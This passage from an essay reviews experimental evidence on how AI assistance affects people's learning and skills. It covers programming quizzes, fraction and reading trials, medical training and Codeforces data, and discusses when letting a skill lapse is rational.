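The evidence about learners is stronger, because several experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, reports that most of them were junior. One group had an AI assistant that could write all the code, and the other group coded by hand. Minutes after the tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average, and the other group scored 67%. The AI group finished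 the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been chance.

The quiz tested reasoning about code as well as memory, and the gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining mistakes, which people need to be able to do to check code that an AI system has written. Anthropic suggests that the group without AI learned more about this because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. But the trial was small, and a quiz taken right after less than half an hour's work, on average, is weak evidence of how good a programmer someone will be in a year.

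*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials involving 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about texts, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI group then lost access to GPT-5 without warning, and both groups did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

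| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, others | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second trial, everyone was screened with a test taken without AI, and the gap between the groups fell from 16 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems in that trial could have been due to chance.

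It is also unclear how much of the gap reflects ability. Participants earned the same whether or not they solved anything, and a skipped problem counted as unsolved. If people would have solved the extra problems they skipped, skipping explains about half of the gap in each trial. Liu and colleagues take skipping as a sign that people had become less persistent. They suggest that people find ordinary effort harder to bear after getting answers in seconds. Some participants may also just have been annoyed to lose the assistant.

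In these trials, the people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, or 5 reading ones, and many of those with AI had practised much less. The results therefore don't show that AI took away an ability people already had. Someone who wanted to learn still loses out, but in the way one would expect from skipping a lesson.

Other experiments suggest the pattern is fairly general. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured how well people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask for simulated AI help. People asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a study in which students learning a game learned less if they could get AI help whenever they wanted. The gap was still there weeks after the training ended,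 so at least in that case it wasn't just a brief disruption from losing the help.

Some contrary evidence comes from *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI did better when they later worked independently than doctors who had trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result. But AI might help in such a case because when the system marks a growth, the trainee can look at it and learn what to look for next time. By contrast, a programmer who pastes in finished code may never look at the part they would have got wrong.

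Nobody knows whether AI is making people less skilled on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Companies have records of how millions of people use AI and what they produce with it, but those records don't show what people could do without it.

### Losing track of what one can do

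People who use AI often misjudge their own performance. *Cognitive Debt*, a review of such research, describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which AI users at every skill level overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated more. It also cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. That trial measured speed rather than reasoning, and the tools have since improved a lot, but programmers who misjudged their speed that badly might also misjudge what they have learned.

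In a widely reported experiment that the same review discusses, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over four months using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions, couldn't accurately recall what they had written, and felt their essays were less their own. When some of them later wrote without ChatGPT, their brains still seemed less engaged.

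The experiment is weak evidence about reasoning because it measured recall and brain activity, not whether anyone had become worse at judging an argument. If its three groups were equal, each had only 18 people. A person who composes less of an essay will remember less of it, and lower brain activity may only mean that the task took less effort. The participants' feeling that the essays weren't quite theirs also suggests that they had some idea of what they had handed over.

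Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers in the Wharton study, says the students understood that too much help would hurt their learning, but when they met a difficult position, "they clicked anyway". So people can knowingly give up a chance to learn. Liu and colleagues also worry that someone who never works alone doesn't find out what they can do.

Ana could test whether she still catches errors as well as she used to by asking a colleague to put a mistake in each of ten replies from the AI system and mix them with some sound ones. If she still catches 60% of errors, she has about a 5% chance of finding three or fewer of the ten, compared with an 88% chance if she catches only 20%. The colleague should include omissions, such as a reply that ignores a patient's symptoms, because Ana could stay good at arithmetic while losing the habit of asking whether the figures apply. She shouldn't rely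 entirely on the result, since people look harder when they know they are being tested than when they are reading a reply on the train.

### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Not everyone who used AI in these experiments learned less. In the second fractions trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI.

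The programmers differed even more. Anthropic sorted those with AI into six groups by watching recordings of their screens:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
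| Asked one or two questions at first but ended up having it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their mistakes | 4 | 24% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as those without AI and still finished quickly, in 22 minutes on average. Those who had the AI fix their mistakes learned the least and were the slowest, at 31 minutes.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, and the groups were tiny, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. People who were already struggling may have been the ones who kept asking the AI to fix their code. In the fractions trial, people who had AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had no AI. Neither group had any help, so the difference must come from who they were or from chance. The difference between those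 who asked for hints and those who asked for answers could have the same explanation. A test beforehand found no significant differences between the groups, but it consisted of only three easy problems.

An experiment can avoid this difficulty by assigning people to different kinds of help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one in 2025 on school mathematics. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot that would give them answers, some with a tutoring version that gave hints, and some without a chatbot. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without one, while students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those without. This is better evidence that the kind of help matters, but it doesn't show that students learn more with a tutoring chatbot than without one.

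Explanations don't seem to help much if people only read them. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree more with wrong answers too. The programmers who learned most were asking about a problem they were working on, so they had to use what they read. Ana could write down her own calculation before she opens the AI's reply, or close the reply and try to rebuild the argument. Either would take her a few minutes and show her what she can still do. Ben could ask for the next step instead of the whole argument. These habits fit the evidence, but none of these experiments tested whether they preserve the ability to catch an AI system's mistakes over several years.

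### When it is rational to let a skill go

People have given up many skills because machines made them unnecessary, and they were often right to. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors could, but they have little reason to practise when they could spend the time on something else.

In the earlier example, if Ana lets her skill lapse, 12 more errors get through in every 1,000 answers. Suppose she would need 36 hours of practice for every 1,000 answers to keep the skill, or three hours for each error avoided. That is well worth it if the errors are wrong diagnoses, but not if they are slightly wrong cooking times. Practice also prevents fewer errors as the system improves. If the system's error rate were 0.5%, practice would prevent only two errors in 1,000 answers, at 18 hours each.

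A hospital can similarly calculate how often it would need to use AI to find more adenomas than before it adopted AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this is right, and that doctors who use AI do 6 points worse without it, as in Poland. The hospital would then need to use AI in more than 43% of examinations (6/14.1). But Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the doctors who worked without AI in such trials may already have been affected by using it at other times. If they were already 6 points worse, doctors using AI would do only 2.1 points better than they originally did without it, and the hospital would need to use AI in more than 74% of examinations (6/8.1). Zhou says that finding out whether this happened would require looking at how each trial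 worked.

The philosopher Andy Clark gives a more positive reason not to worry. *Cognitive Debt* reports his argument that people have always thought with the help of tools, and that players of the board game Go began to explore new strategies after AI systems showed them unfamiliar ones. But Go players still have to choose their own moves in a game, so they are a better example of AI use that preserves learning than of giving up a skill.

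Comparing AI to calculators also makes AI look more reliable than it is, because calculators almost never make mistakes. When people press the wrong key, they can often tell from the size of the result, as the bookkeeper could with her £40,000. Accountants stopped doing sums by hand but could still notice an implausible answer. Someone who stops reasoning about screening tests may lose the ability to notice a wrong answer as well as the ability to work out the right one. Liu and colleagues add that a person can't learn algebra without first learning fractions, even if a machine could do the fractions. So it may be fine for an adult to forget a skill that a child still needs to learn.

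The risk that the system will be unavailable is the most obvious danger, but it may matter less than people expect. Suppose the system is down 1% of the time, so Ana has to answer 10 of her 1,000 questions alone, and losing her skill raises her error rate on those from 10% to 30%. She makes two more mistakes, compared with the 12 extra errors that get through while the system is working. Outages do more harm when a decision can't wait, as in an aeroplane. *Cognitive Debt* cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of what happens when pilots depend too much on automation, though accidents like this have several causes.

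Unusual cases are a more serious problem. A doctor who has used AI to diagnose every ordinary patient may one day see a patient whose illness the system fails to identify. The doctor then most needs to be able to diagnose without help, but people build that skill mainly on ordinary cases. So people can't stay good at hard cases without practising on some easy ones too.

It also matters whether the loss is reversible. If the Norwegian trial's result holds, and doctors do as well as before once they stop using AI, they risk little by using it. A student who never learned to read test results would have to learn from scratch, and may have to start just after the system has failed. It is therefore safer to let a skill lapse after learning it than never to learn it.

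Many people won't make any of these calculations and will use the system a little more each month until they can't do without it. This is absorption by default, applied to a skill instead of a belief. Even if they would have been right to give up the skill, they won't know that they should stop relying on themselves to catch errors. Someone who gives up the skill deliberately can arrange another check, such as asking the clinic about any result that affects treatment.

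### Is it enough if some people stay competent?

Perhaps Ana can safely let her skill fade because statisticians will keep theirs. Few people can service their own cars, and this causes no great harm as long as there are mechanics.

One expert can correct an error for everyone who shares it, but relying on experts in this way works badly for errors about one person. The system's 9% was right for people without symptoms, so a statistician who checked it against the published studies would have found nothing wrong. Only someone who knew about Ana's symptoms and understood why they mattered could have corrected it. Ana has to be able to do that herself or see someone who can.

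The people who stay competent would also have to do so while using AI themselves. The Polish doctors were experts that patients depend on, and their skills may have declined. New experts are needed too, and *Cognitive Debt* warns that beginners may never develop professional judgement if AI takes over the simple work they used to do. That would extend Hila's worry about society to people who haven't started their careers yet.

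Tests without AI may help people keep their ability to reason unaided. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. But this wasn't true of those on the official teams for two major international programming contests, which don't allow AI. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, those whose records had shifted more towards AI use tended to do better than the others when working without it.

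The study can't show that AI caused either pattern, and exceptionally good programmers may learn well however they practise. But the results fit the idea that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one is learning, and that a test without AI can show which one. Medical schools and employers could use such tests to make sure some people can still catch AI's mistakes. They would need to repeat the tests during people's careers, because a doctor who passes early on may later lose the ability to work unaided.
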